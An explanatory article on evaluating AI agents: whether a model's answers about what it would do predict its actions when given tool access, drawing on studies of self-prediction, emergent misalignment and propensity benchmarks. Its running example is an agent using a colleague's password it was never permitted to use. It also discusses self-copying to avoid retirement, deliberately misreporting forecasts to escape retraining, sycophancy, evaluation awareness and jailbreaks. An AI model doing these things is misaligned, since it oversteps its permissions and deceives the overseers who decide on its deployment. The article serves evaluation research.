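# Asking AI models what they would do, and observing what they do when given access

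## The two ways of probing a model, and the steps between them

Before letting a language model send email, run code or move money, an AI developer can investigate what the model would do in two ways. It can describe a situation and ask the model how it would act, or it can give the model access, in a simulation or for real, and record what happens. Asking takes seconds and harms nobody. Granting access shows how the model behaves, but the time and risk involved increase with the power granted. Researchers compare the two methods to learn how well a model's answers predict its actions.

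### How a language model comes to act

On its own, a language model only takes in text and produces a continuation, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Programmers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a scaffold, which is ordinary software that supplies the model's inputs, tools and memory and carries out its actions. The scaffold is also called a harness, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the task and a list of tools, with the format for calling each one. If the model's response contains a correctly formatted call, such as a request to open a certain file, the scaffold opens the file and adds its contents to the next prompt. The model then produces more text, and the loop repeats until the task ends, with no person stepping in.

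Whether a model is answering a question or acting, it takes in text and produces text. A login command in a chat window is only text for a person to read, but a scaffold can parse the same command and execute it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a model able to describe an action may not be able to perform it, and concludes that evaluators often need to assess the complete system, including its tools, credentials and environment.

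An affordance is something a model is able to do in its situation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines affordances as the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to an AI system. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses the word differently, applying it to an agent's components and design, and counts running code as a capability. An affordance also differs from a permission. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) lists what a system has access to separately from what it is permitted to do, and the two lists need not match.

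Suppose a company runs an agent to repair its nightly sales report. The report fails because the agent's database account can read tables but cannot change them. While looking through old configuration files, the agent finds a colleague's administrator password in plain text. It could use the password to finish the repair in a minute; otherwise it has to write to the database team and wait until morning. The password is an affordance, but nobody has given the agent permission to use it.

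Whether the agent can log in is a question of capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Any competent agent can type in a password, so the open question is whether it tends to do so, which is a question of propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that assigns responsibilities. It may let gender or age influence the result, even though it finds the best allocation when those factors are absent. Testing its skill at allocation would not reveal this bias. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for providers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk. It puts offensive cyber skills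 under capabilities, "lawlessness" under propensities, and access to tools and the level of human oversight under affordances.

### From a question to live access

Asking a model what it would do and giving it access to act are two ends of a range. A rubric in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) scores test scenarios from 1, for a purely advisory conversation, to 10, for broad and direct powers to act. The score depends on what the scenario makes available, whether or not the model uses it. An elicitation protocol is the form in which an evaluator presents a situation to a model. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, use the term for everything from a one-token choice to a simulated mailbox. They keep the underlying dilemma the same and change its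 presentation in stages, adding a fictional setting, open-ended answers, tools, several turns and finally facts that the model has to find for itself. If behaviour changes from one protocol to the next, the added feature is the most obvious possible cause.

In the most abstract protocol, the evaluator describes no specific situation and asks how often the model uses access that nobody gave it. The answer is a self-report, a statement of how the model tends to behave, based on a bare description. A self-report is easier to check if it gives a number. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models forecast their behaviour for each condition without working through the test items. One such behaviour is caving in, measured by how many initially correct answers in each subject the model abandons when the user insists on a different one. An evaluator could likewise ask the agent, "Out of a hundred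 repair jobs in which you find someone else's password, in how many would you log in?" Asking costs almost nothing, but the answer may reproduce what people have written about AI systems at large and have little to do with this model. Evaluators can check for that with a generic-agent question, which asks the same thing, in the same words, about capable AI agents in general.

An evaluator can instead show the model the exact situation, including the task prompt, the directory listing and the file with the password in it, and ask what it would do. The answer is an item-informed self-prediction, which the evaluator can later score by running the same item. Somebody has to write the item first, so this method already requires a good part of the work of an access test. The answer can also be interpreted in two ways, which *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum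 and Young, 2026) distinguishes. On the direct reading, the description triggers the same internal processes as the real situation would, so the answer is a sample of the behaviour itself. On the indirect reading, the model predicts what it would do in a situation it does not believe it is in. An evaluator cannot tell from the wording of an answer which of the two occurred.

A forced choice gives the model only two options: (A) log in with the password, or (B) leave it and write to the database team. The evaluator can compare the options without sampling an answer, because many models expose the scores, or logits, from which they compute the probability of each possible next token. Jaipersaud and Creager subtract the score for B from the score for A to get a difference d, then convert it to a probability of the harmful option with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A difference of 0 gives 50%,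 a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and −3 gives about 5%. They average over paraphrases and over prompts with the options swapped, so that a preference for the letter A is not mistaken for a preference for using the password. Of the precise measurements in the range, this one takes the least work because it needs no sampled answers and no grader, but it does require access to the model's token probabilities. Its weakness is that the formula divides all the probability between A and B, so it cannot show that a model would have reported the stray password to the security team instead.

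Free text lifts that restriction. The evaluator describes the situation, asks for the next action, collects many answers and has a judge, usually another language model, sort them into harmful, refusing and neither. Jaipersaud and Creager point out that the commonly reported figure, the harmful share of all answers, is a product of two others: the share of answers that settle the dilemma at all, and the share of those that settle it harmfully. Suppose that out of a hundred answers ten use the password, ten decline to, and eighty ask for more information. The harmful rate is 10%. It is also 10% for a model that uses the password ten times and declines ninety times, yet the first model was evenly split whenever it came to the point. The price of the extra detail is sampling error plus whatever the judge misreads. And the password still opens nothing, since a free-text answer, like all the protocols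 before it, is a reply to a hypothetical question and triggers no action. (It can have effects by another route, if a colleague reads the advice and follows it.)

Granted access begins with a single tool call. The scaffold offers the agent two functions, one that logs in with the found password and one that files an access request, and the evaluator records which one the model calls. The functions may only return canned replies. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) builds a large set of tests on this pattern, with harmless stand-ins for tools in areas such as cyberattack and biological weapons. With these stand-ins, the tests can show whether a model would attempt such an attack even if it could not carry one out unaided. Each task offers a safe tool and a harmful one that do the same job. The instructions state that both reach the goal and warn against the harmful one.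 Then every valid call to the safe tool fails with an error message that blames the tool system, while other messages add pressure by mentioning deadlines or scarce resources. Because either tool would complete the task, the choice between them is evidence of propensity rather than skill. The log also shows which function the model called, so the evaluator does not need a judge. However, offering a safe tool beside a forbidden one unavoidably gives the model a strong hint about the dilemma. The harmful tool's name can also be a hint, so *PropensityBench* runs its scenarios under both alarming and innocuous names.

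In a simulated environment, the agent has to discover the dilemma by itself, by finding the password in a mock file system and a mailbox full of lunch plans and release notes. The evaluator sees the whole course of action, including whether the agent went looking for credentials, whether it tried the password before or after writing to the database team, and whether it mentioned the login in its report. Building and debugging such an environment takes weeks. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* suggests at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations of serious risks. Many runs may be wasted because the agent never opens the right file, and it is wrong to count those runs as good behaviour. The model may also recognise that it is being tested if, for example, every file has the same date and colleagues reply within a second. Researchers call this evaluation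 awareness. When it happens, good conduct is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, and bad conduct is ambiguous because the model may be playing along with what it treats as fiction.

A sandbox replaces the mock-up with working tools inside a closed-off computer system. The database is real, the password opens it, and only the customer records are invented. The evaluator can therefore observe the effects of an agent's actions as well as what it attempts. After logging in, an agent might create a second account for later use, or copy the password into a script where the next employee will find it, even if the sandbox's designer foresaw neither. The evaluator also has to keep the system closed off, because one overlooked network route would give the agent live access.

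With live access, the model works on the company's own database on an ordinary night. The evaluator can observe the conduct in question directly instead of inferring it from a simulation. But nobody can rerun that night a hundred times to catch a habit that appears in one run out of a hundred, and when the habit does appear, customers bear the damage. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that a maximally realistic test without precautions may cause the harm it should help to prevent. They propose setting harmless goals, making damage difficult and leaving little incentive for it. These precautions are sensible, but each makes the test somewhat more like the sandbox.

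### What a useful answer would have to be

A company could safely test the password case, but not the behaviours that worry researchers most, such as a model copying itself to an outside server, disabling the software that monitors it or attacking a power grid. Giving a model the real access needed to observe these would be unsafe, and the more power a simulation appears to give the model, the harder it probably is to make convincing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes the granting of affordances and permissions inside AI companies as a strategic decision, since a system with more resources and fewer restrictions may do harder work and give its owner a competitive advantage. Companies will make these decisions with or without good evidence. Reliable answers from models would therefore be very useful, because an evaluator could ask about thousands of situations in an afternoon without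 endangering anyone. However, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that questionnaires lack validity for agents.

An evaluator can check a model's answer against its behavior only if the answer is a prediction, such as "I would not use the password." The evaluator can run the situation and see whether the prediction was true or, if it was given as a rate, how far off it was. "Using the password is wrong" is a value statement, and the model wouldn't refute it by logging in, just as people who sincerely condemn lying still lie. Studies often treat the two kinds of answer as interchangeable. In the questionnaires that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young survey, some items have the model judge the ethics of an action and others have it say how it would behave, and evaluators read both as signs of how safe the model is.

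"I will not use the password" is a commitment, but it is easily mistaken for a prediction. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give an example of a questionnaire item that tells a model its developer is about to retire it, then asks whether it will copy itself. A "no" could be a prediction or a promise. The difference matters because a promise is supposed to influence the later act, and it can do so only if the model still has access to it then. A language model retains nothing from one chat session to the next, so the agent that opens the configuration file on Tuesday night has no record of what the same model promised on Monday unless the scaffold has put it in the prompt.

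## Why an answer about an action may not match the action

A questionnaire has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. A psychologist who writes one on extraversion, for example, has to show that people who score high on it also behave like extraverts in daily life. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the questionnaires researchers give to language models need construct validity too, but lack it as tests of how agents behave. Some items are very easy to pass. In one from TrustLLM, a widely cited set of trustworthiness tests, the model is told that it is babysitting and must choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe while following the parents' instructions. A correct answer is weak evidence of how the model would run a household.

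### What a questionnaire takes for granted

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that any judgement of a model's safety based on such answers relies on two assumptions. Scaffold-generalization is the assumption that a bare model's answers about a described situation carry over to what the same model does in the real situation with a scaffold around it. Situation-generalization is the assumption that the model's behaviour in some situations carries over to the others it will meet. Suppose the model behind the sales-report agent says, when asked, that it would leave a colleague's password alone. The company can rely on this answer for the repair job only if scaffold-generalization holds. To rely on it after moving the agent to payroll or customer refunds, the company needs situation-generalization to hold as well.

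Tests with granted access also depend on situation-generalization. An engineer can call a car safe after a few test drives because it will behave much the same on the next road. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that nobody can assume this of an agent, and that a few bad deviations can change the verdict on an agent that otherwise behaves well. They concentrate on scaffold-generalization because they think researchers have neglected it. An access test has an advantage here because it puts the agent itself into the situation, but only with the scaffold the evaluator chose. Once a developer sells access to a model, customers can build scaffolds the developer has never seen.

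### A question and a workspace

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare two inputs about self-copying to show how much a question can differ from a situation. One is the questionnaire item about retirement and self-copying mentioned earlier, which gives every relevant fact in a few short paragraphs. An email announces that a version with more safety training will replace the model the next day, and the model can run code and access the company's files, so it could secretly copy itself.

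The other input is the workspace an agent might see on such a day. People are arranging lunch in a chat channel. In an email headed "New Model!", a colleague says the company's model will be updated to a new version tomorrow and looks forward to its edgier personality. The workspace also contains a fire safety policy, banter about a rival lab's agent, and an open folder with instructions for updating the models the company uses internally. Nobody mentions retirement, copying or secrecy. Before the agent faces any dilemma, it has to work out that it is the old version, that the update will end its use, and that it may be able to access its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

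The pair is an illustration, not an experiment. Asking a model what it would do could overstate the danger as well as understate it, because an agent that never realizes the email concerns it will not copy anything, whatever it would have said when asked.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe four differences between a questioned model and an agent: their inputs, outputs, interaction with the environment and internal processing. A question states only the relevant facts, while an agent has to find them among irrelevant details such as lunch plans. A questioned model usually picks from a few prewritten options, whereas an agent acts through small steps, such as opening a folder or starting a transfer, each of which may look harmless by itself. An agent also sees the results of its actions and can respond to them. If a copy command fails, it can read the error message and try another route,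 and its context then includes a record of its earlier attempts. Finally, a scaffold may prompt the agent to plan, break up the task and consult stored notes, none of which happens in a typical questionnaire.

A jailbreak is a text designed to make a model do what its developer trained it not to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that models respond differently when asked what they would do with a jailbreak than when they receive one. A model may sincerely predict that it would refuse, if "sincerely" can apply to a model, and then comply when given the jailbreak.

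### How strong the evidence is

Much of the evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite concerns skill. Schick and colleagues gave a model tools and measured 27.3% accuracy on a set of time-related questions, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without tools and 0.8% for a larger one. Yao and colleagues used a simple scaffold to raise a model's success at the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, from about 7% to as much as 74%. These large effects show that a scaffold changes what a model can do, but a model that gets better at arithmetic won't necessarily become more willing to use a stolen password.

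Other findings come closer to measuring propensity. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry out the same requests inside an agent scaffold, without any jailbreak. This is evidence against treating a chat response as a sample of how a model behaves as an agent. It is weaker evidence about whether models can predict their own actions, because a model that refuses a request in chat has not predicted what it would do as an agent.

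Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also suggest why a model's answers might look better than its actions. Developers commonly train models to be safe by having people or other models compare two text responses to a short prompt and reinforcing the preferred one. A questionnaire closely resembles that training, so it tests the model in the setting where the developer has worked hardest on its conduct. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model this kind of training, it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. If that result is typical, good questionnaire results mainly show that the training worked on questionnaires. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that it remains unclear how much answers and actions differ in general.

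### The case for asking anyway

A question can differ greatly from the situation it describes and still help predict what someone will do there. Filling in a personality questionnaire is nothing like going to a party, but a validated questionnaire can help a psychologist guess who will talk to strangers at one. Finding out whether answers predict actions requires measuring the correlation between them.

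A model's answers may be a better guide to its actions than a person's are, because the same network produces both the answers and the tool calls. If an evaluator pastes in everything the agent would see, including the tool list and the cluttered workspace, and asks for the next command, the input is nearly the same as in the access test, and the network may well run nearly the same computation. For a single step, such a question differs little from a test in which the tool call returns a canned reply. A long task is harder to put into a question, because the evaluator has to supply the result of every earlier step, either by running the agent or by making the results up.

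Much of the argument about inputs and outputs therefore counts more against short questions with ready-made options than against detailed ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young would answer that even a detailed description may not put a model into the same internal state as the real situation, since models can sometimes distinguish evaluations from other transcripts and behave differently when they do.

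They also point to prompt sensitivity, the tendency of models to change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. Contradictory predictions about the same situation cannot all be true, and psychologists hold that a measure has to be reliable before it can be valid. This is a strong objection to relying on a single yes-or-no answer, but a weaker one to predicting a rate. An agent's conduct also varies with the wording of its prompt, so the quantity to predict is a frequency, and an evaluator can average the forecasts over many wordings. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that averaging helps much, because behaviours often differ in kind rather than degree. But an evaluator can still count how often a particular behaviour occurs, such as the number of nights on which an agent logs in with a found password.

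They call both their theoretical reasons and their evidence preliminary, and say that whether scaffold-generalization is true is an open empirical question.

### What a model would have to know about itself

Even if a question does not trigger the same computation as the situation it describes, the model's answer can still correctly predict what the model would do. In their appendices, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young split this possibility into two assumptions. The knowledge assumption is that the model has reliable information about how it would act in the described situation with the relevant scaffold. The transmission assumption is that the model passes that information on when asked.

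A model may not know how it would act, partly because of how it is trained. People have spent years watching themselves act, but a model's first and largest round of training uses text written before the model existed, which contains nothing about its conduct. Later training gives it little incentive to predict itself, and after training it does not learn from what it has done. Some models trained on their own responses do predict those responses better than other models given the same training. But these successes concern simple properties, such as the second character of a response, and do not extend to longer outputs. To predict its own conduct as an agent, a model would have to simulate the situation, have a good picture of itself, and combine the two.

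A short description makes prediction harder because it fits many different situations. Suppose "you find a colleague's password while repairing a report" describes a thousand possible nights, and the agent would log in on five of them, when the report is due within the hour and nobody on the database team is answering. "I would not use it" is then correct for 995 nights. The useful answer is that the agent would log in 0.5% of the time, or about twice a year if the job runs every night. To give that answer, the model would have to think of the five unusual nights and weight them correctly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young regard such rare cases as especially difficult to predict, and the worst outcomes are likely to be among them.

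Evaluators also cannot easily check whether a model can accurately predict its own conduct. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, research on the internal workings of models cannot yet establish this. Comparing the model's predictions with its conduct would, but that requires observing the very conduct the evaluator wanted to predict. Evaluators can therefore make the comparison only where it is safe to observe the conduct.

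The transmission assumption can fail with or without deception. Some researchers describe language models as playing characters from their training text. If so, the character answering the question may not know what the network would do when a scaffold has it play another character, such as a tireless database engineer.

### Telling the failures apart

A model's prediction of its own action can be wrong because the model does not know what it would do, gives the flattering answer, or misreports on purpose. The question may also leave out something that would have affected the action. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young use the word "deception" broadly enough to cover both flattery and deliberate misreporting, but the two need different remedies, because neutral wording can reduce flattery but no wording will reliably get the truth from a model that intends to hide it.

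Suppose the model behind the sales-report agent predicts that it would never use the password, but uses it in 30 of 100 sandbox runs.

The evaluator can start by checking the question for missing facts. She adds what the agent had in front of it, one piece at a time: the deadline, the failed login, the database team's out-of-office reply. If the model's forecast rises towards 30% when she adds the out-of-office reply, the original question was missing a relevant fact. If the forecast stays at zero even when the question includes the agent's entire prompt, something other than missing facts explains why the forecast didn't match the action.

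The wording of a question can also hint at the ethical answer. *Current ethical benchmarks leave a trail of breadcrumbs*, from the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter, gives an example from ANIMA, a test of models' concern for animals. A traveller to Thailand is undecided between an elephant trek and an elephant sanctuary. In its visible reasoning, DeepSeek v3 called this a common dilemma and inferred that the traveller probably wanted help making an ethical choice. The newsletter argues that people who discuss treks and sanctuaries side by side are nearly always animal advocates, so a model can give the humane answer by completing a familiar pattern, even if it doesn't suspect a test. An agent booking an entire holiday might find the trek in a list of excursions, without that cue. An evaluator can test for this effect by removing the cue from the question, or adding it to the agent's task,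 and checking whether the model's answer and action then match.

If a model mispredicts its actions out of ignorance, it should also do so on questions where it has no reason to misrepresent them. The evaluator can ask whether the agent will read the error log before the configuration file, or how many commands it will run before it stops. No particular answer to either question would make the model look better. If its forecasts on such points are as poor as its forecast about the password, and miss in both directions, it probably does not know what it will do. Its tone will be of little help, because a model with no idea what it would do may still answer with confidence. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter observes that the training after a model's first round on existing text mostly rewards correct answers to problems that a grader can check, and seldom rewards an admission of ignorance.

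A model may tend to predict that it would do what the questioner seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy. An evaluator can test for this by asking the same question first as a security officer and then as a manager who complains about agents that keep stopping to ask permission. If the model tells the officer it would hold back and tells the manager it would take initiative, but behaves the same way in the sandbox, it is fitting its prediction to the questioner. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe sycophancy as widespread in current models and as a plausible by-product of training on people's preferences.

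The newsletter goes further and suggests that tests of values may largely measure how well a model can guess what the grader wants. It reports a modest correlation between six models' scores on the animal-welfare test and their scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer what the puzzle-maker had in mind. It rightly calls this evidence weak, since six models are very few and newer models tend to improve at many things at once.

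To show that a model misreports on purpose, an evaluator needs evidence that it has a more accurate forecast than the one it gives. That forecast may appear in the model's written reasoning before the answer. The evaluator can also vary the stated consequences, telling the model in one version that predicting a login will lead to retraining and in the other that nothing will follow. The questioner's apparent wishes stay the same in both, so flattery alone should not change the forecast. If the model predicts logins only when told that nothing will follow, deliberate misreporting becomes the better explanation. An unchanged forecast would not rule out deliberate misreporting, because the model may not believe what the evaluator says about the consequences. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest that a model has a stronger incentive to deceive when its goals are about to change than when somebody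 is merely assessing its behaviour, so misreporting would be more likely in the version that threatens retraining.

Several of these failures can occur together. A model that cannot predict what it would do may give whatever answer sounds best, and its errors will then lean in the same direction as those of a model that shapes its answers to please. The questions about log files help distinguish the two, because they test how well the model predicts its actions when no answer sounds better than another.

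### How to earn trust in a test

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that evaluators have to put agents into realistic situations where they have a real opportunity to misbehave. They allow that questionnaires could work in two cases. The first is for narrow risks within chat, where the answer can itself be the harmful act, as when a model gives instructions for making a poison. The second is when a questionnaire's designers can demonstrate its construct validity.

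For that demonstration, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose an experiment with model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to show a known bad behaviour. The starting hypothesis is that the questionnaire cannot detect the behaviour. Researchers might train a model to use any credentials it finds, confirm in many agent runs that it does so, and then give it the questionnaire. If its answers look as harmless as an ordinary model's, the questionnaire has failed. If its answers reveal the behaviour often enough, across different scaffolds and situations, the researchers can reject the hypothesis and conclude that the questionnaire has some validity. The proposal also includes models whose good or bad behaviour arose without such training, because a questionnaire might detect only behaviour that was deliberately trained.

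This procedure is sensible, but, as they acknowledge, it assumes that models do not choose their answers to defeat the test. Studying a model organism that openly reports its habit teaches researchers little about a model that conceals one. The procedure is just as necessary for tests that give models access. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young prefer recent tests that use agent scaffolds, such as AgentHarm, in which agents carried out requests that the same models refused in chat. But they say that the construct validity of these tests has not been demonstrated either.

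### What people say and what they do

Social scientists knew about the gap between answers and actions long before language models existed. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere spent two years driving around the United States with a Chinese couple, at a time of strong anti-Chinese feeling. They visited 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to each business to ask whether it would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said no. Businesses the travellers had not visited gave similar replies, so the visits probably did not cause the negative answers.

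The study has weaknesses. About half the businesses never replied, and the person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the desk. The letter also asked about Chinese guests in general, but the desk clerk saw a neatly dressed, smiling couple. Firmin (2010), in *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere's Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study*, considers the study relatively robust but impossible to replicate today.

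People often cite LaPiere's study as proof that attitudes and behaviour diverge. *Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) calls that a misreading. It argues that a true attitude is a tendency to act in a certain way, and that LaPiere found a discrepancy between that tendency and what a questionnaire measures. In AI evaluation terms, on this view, he found that the questionnaire was a poor measure of propensity. LaPiere described social attitudes as seldom more than "a verbal response to a symbolic situation" (quoted in Sechrest, 2010, *Not all attitudes are created equal*).

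His result also shows that people sometimes act better than they say they would. The hoteliers described themselves as more discriminatory than they had been, in line with the prejudice of the time. More often, people overestimate how well they will behave. In *Feeling "holier than thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) start from the finding that people typically think themselves more likely than their peers to act generously, and ask whether the mistake is in predicting themselves or others. According to an article in The Psychologist, research has found that people predict their peers' behaviour more accurately than their own, which suggests that they misjudge themselves more than others.

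There is a similar gap between what people say and do in moral dilemmas. Bostyn and colleagues (2018, cited in Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young) found that people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas like the trolley problem, where harming one individual spares several, did not predict their decisions in a real dilemma. FeldmanHall and colleagues found that the less people knew about the context, the more their hypothetical answers differed from what they did. Expertise in ethics does not seem to close the gap. In the studies that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young collect, professional ethicists vote and answer students' emails about as often as their colleagues do, and return library books less often.

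The finding about context probably applies to models too, since it concerns what the question contains. So does a related finding, that answers predict an act better when the question closely matches it. Whether people said on a questionnaire that they would sign a petition for open housing was a better predictor of signing it than whether they said they would sell their home to any qualified buyer. Likewise, an evaluator who wants to know what a model would do with passwords it finds should ask about that, rather than about respect for security in general.

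The finding about peers is less safe to apply to AI models. People know their peers from watching them, while much of what a model has read about AI agents describes older systems or fictional ones. A model asked what a generic agent would do may therefore answer from a stereotype rather than from experience. Even if a model's errors are in the same direction as people's, they may not have the same causes, such as wanting to think well of oneself.

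Models do have one advantage as subjects, since an evaluator can ask the question in one session and present the situation in another, with nothing carried over between them, and repeat both as often as she likes. LaPiere, by contrast, waited six months before writing to the hotels so that they would have time to forget his visit.

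## Tests of whether models can predict their own behaviour

Self-prediction is easiest to test on a single short answer, because a researcher can compare the model's forecast directly with its reply. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) did this in *Looking Inward* with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The results were encouraging, and later researchers still build on the design, though the models are now old.

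### Predicting a single answer

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict a property of their answer to a prompt, such as its second character. For example, a model might complete the prompt "Complete this sentence: Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", so the correct prediction would be "u". If the researchers had asked for the whole answer, the model could have got it right without predicting anything, by ignoring the rest of the question and completing the sentence. For other prompts, they asked whether the model would give an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

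At first the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model, training it further on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The improvement alone does not show self-knowledge, because 30,000 examples would teach any capable model something about GPT-4o's behaviour. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model, Llama, on the same examples. Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4%. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8% accuracy, while Llama predicted itself with 48.5%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general predictive ability cannot explain the gap. More examples would not have closed it, because GPT-4o's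 accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000. Only GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage in predicting itself (0.8 percentage points).

The trained models also made predictions that their training examples could not have taught them directly. The examples contained only each model's most likely answer, but the models also learned roughly how likely their other answers were. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a perfect forecast of the second letter gives "a" a 70% chance. Training reduced Llama's error on such forecasts from 23.0 to 8.7, where zero is perfect, while a second model trained on Llama's behaviour only reached 21.3. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and this changed how GPT-4o replied to other prompts as well. Although they gave it no new examples of self-prediction,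 its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Before producing any text, the network would work out "Fuji" in its earlier layers and pick out the second letter in later ones. A second model cannot run Llama's network, so it has to rely on patterns in Llama's past answers. Binder and colleagues did not look inside the models to check for self-simulation, but it would explain why the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. A network probably cannot compose an entire review internally before producing its first word.

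The failure on sycophancy matters more for judging agents. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would change an answer when the user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. But GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time, so Llama had no advantage in predicting its own behaviour. Binder and colleagues also concede that their successes have no practical use, because anyone who wants to know the second letter of an answer can run the prompt.

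### Describing a trained-in habit

Models can sometimes describe their habits without being trained to predict their own behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples that showed a habit, such as making risky decisions or writing insecure code, but never named it. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model trained on insecure code could then state, "The code I write is insecure."

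*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports inducing behavioural self-awareness, a model's ability to describe its own behaviour, with a single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest set of extra weights that this kind of fine-tuning can add. Adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activity reproduced the full behavioural effect. It also reports that the internal representations involved were specific to each domain, so a model that can describe its coding habits may be unable to describe how it handles passwords.

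In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models' descriptions of themselves change as their behaviour gets worse and then recovers. They used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated areas too. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions, then realigned the models by fine-tuning them again on correct answers or secure code.

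At each stage, the researchers gave the models 320 prompts, such as requests for insults or illegal advice, meant to provoke harmful replies, and scored the worst of ten replies to each. They also had the models rate themselves as harmless or harmful in four formats. In the least direct format, the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait.

The original models' harmfulness averaged 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on wrong trivia answers raised it to 0.71, and realignment lowered it to 0.43. These models rated their own harmfulness at 0.62 after the trivia training and 0.14 after realignment. For the models trained on code, realignment lowered measured harmfulness from 0.39 to 0.24 and self-rated harmfulness from 0.36 to 0.23. Across all 15 versions of the models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

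The self-ratings followed real changes in behaviour, but they exaggerated the trivia models' recovery. Measured harmfulness fell by about 40% and self-rated harmfulness by almost 80%, though the two scales are not directly comparable. The gap came mainly from the smaller models, which remained much more harmful than their self-ratings suggested. The full-size model did recover, from 0.80 to 0.18.

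Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to call itself misaligned as part of the trained behaviour, without examining itself. This explanation is especially simple for the trivia models, which learned to give wrong answers, because "harmful" was the wrong answer when the original model was asked whether it was harmless or harmful. The weaker effect in the code models fits this explanation, but it also fits Vaugrante and colleagues' view that insecure code may have misaligned the models less. Asking the models about AI agents in general would help test the explanation. If a misaligned model also called AI agents in general harmful, its self-rating would not be specifically about itself.

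### Predicting rates across situations

Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent usually wants to know how often it will misbehave and in which situations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar test whether models can predict this about themselves, using nine evaluations, fifteen prediction methods and twelve models. Six of the twelve are small and mid-size models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each counted twice, with and without written reasoning.

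Five of the evaluations are short exchanges covering demographic bias, factual knowledge, sycophancy, lying under pressure and reward hacking, which here means choosing an exam answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points. The other four are agentic. One is PropensityBench, which gives the model both safe and forbidden tools. Two record how often an airline's customer-service agent breaks company policy and how often it hands the customer to a human. The last, agentic misalignment, has scenarios where a model can blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die.

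Blandfort and Pawar divide each evaluation into conditions and measure a rate for each one. In the sycophancy test, each condition is one of 57 academic subjects, such as law or chemistry, with 20 multiple-choice questions, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer under pressure. A prediction method estimates the rate for each subject, and its score is the correlation r between the predicted and measured rates. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly. A score of 0 means that the predictions don't help identify the riskier subjects, as when a method predicts the same rate for all of them.

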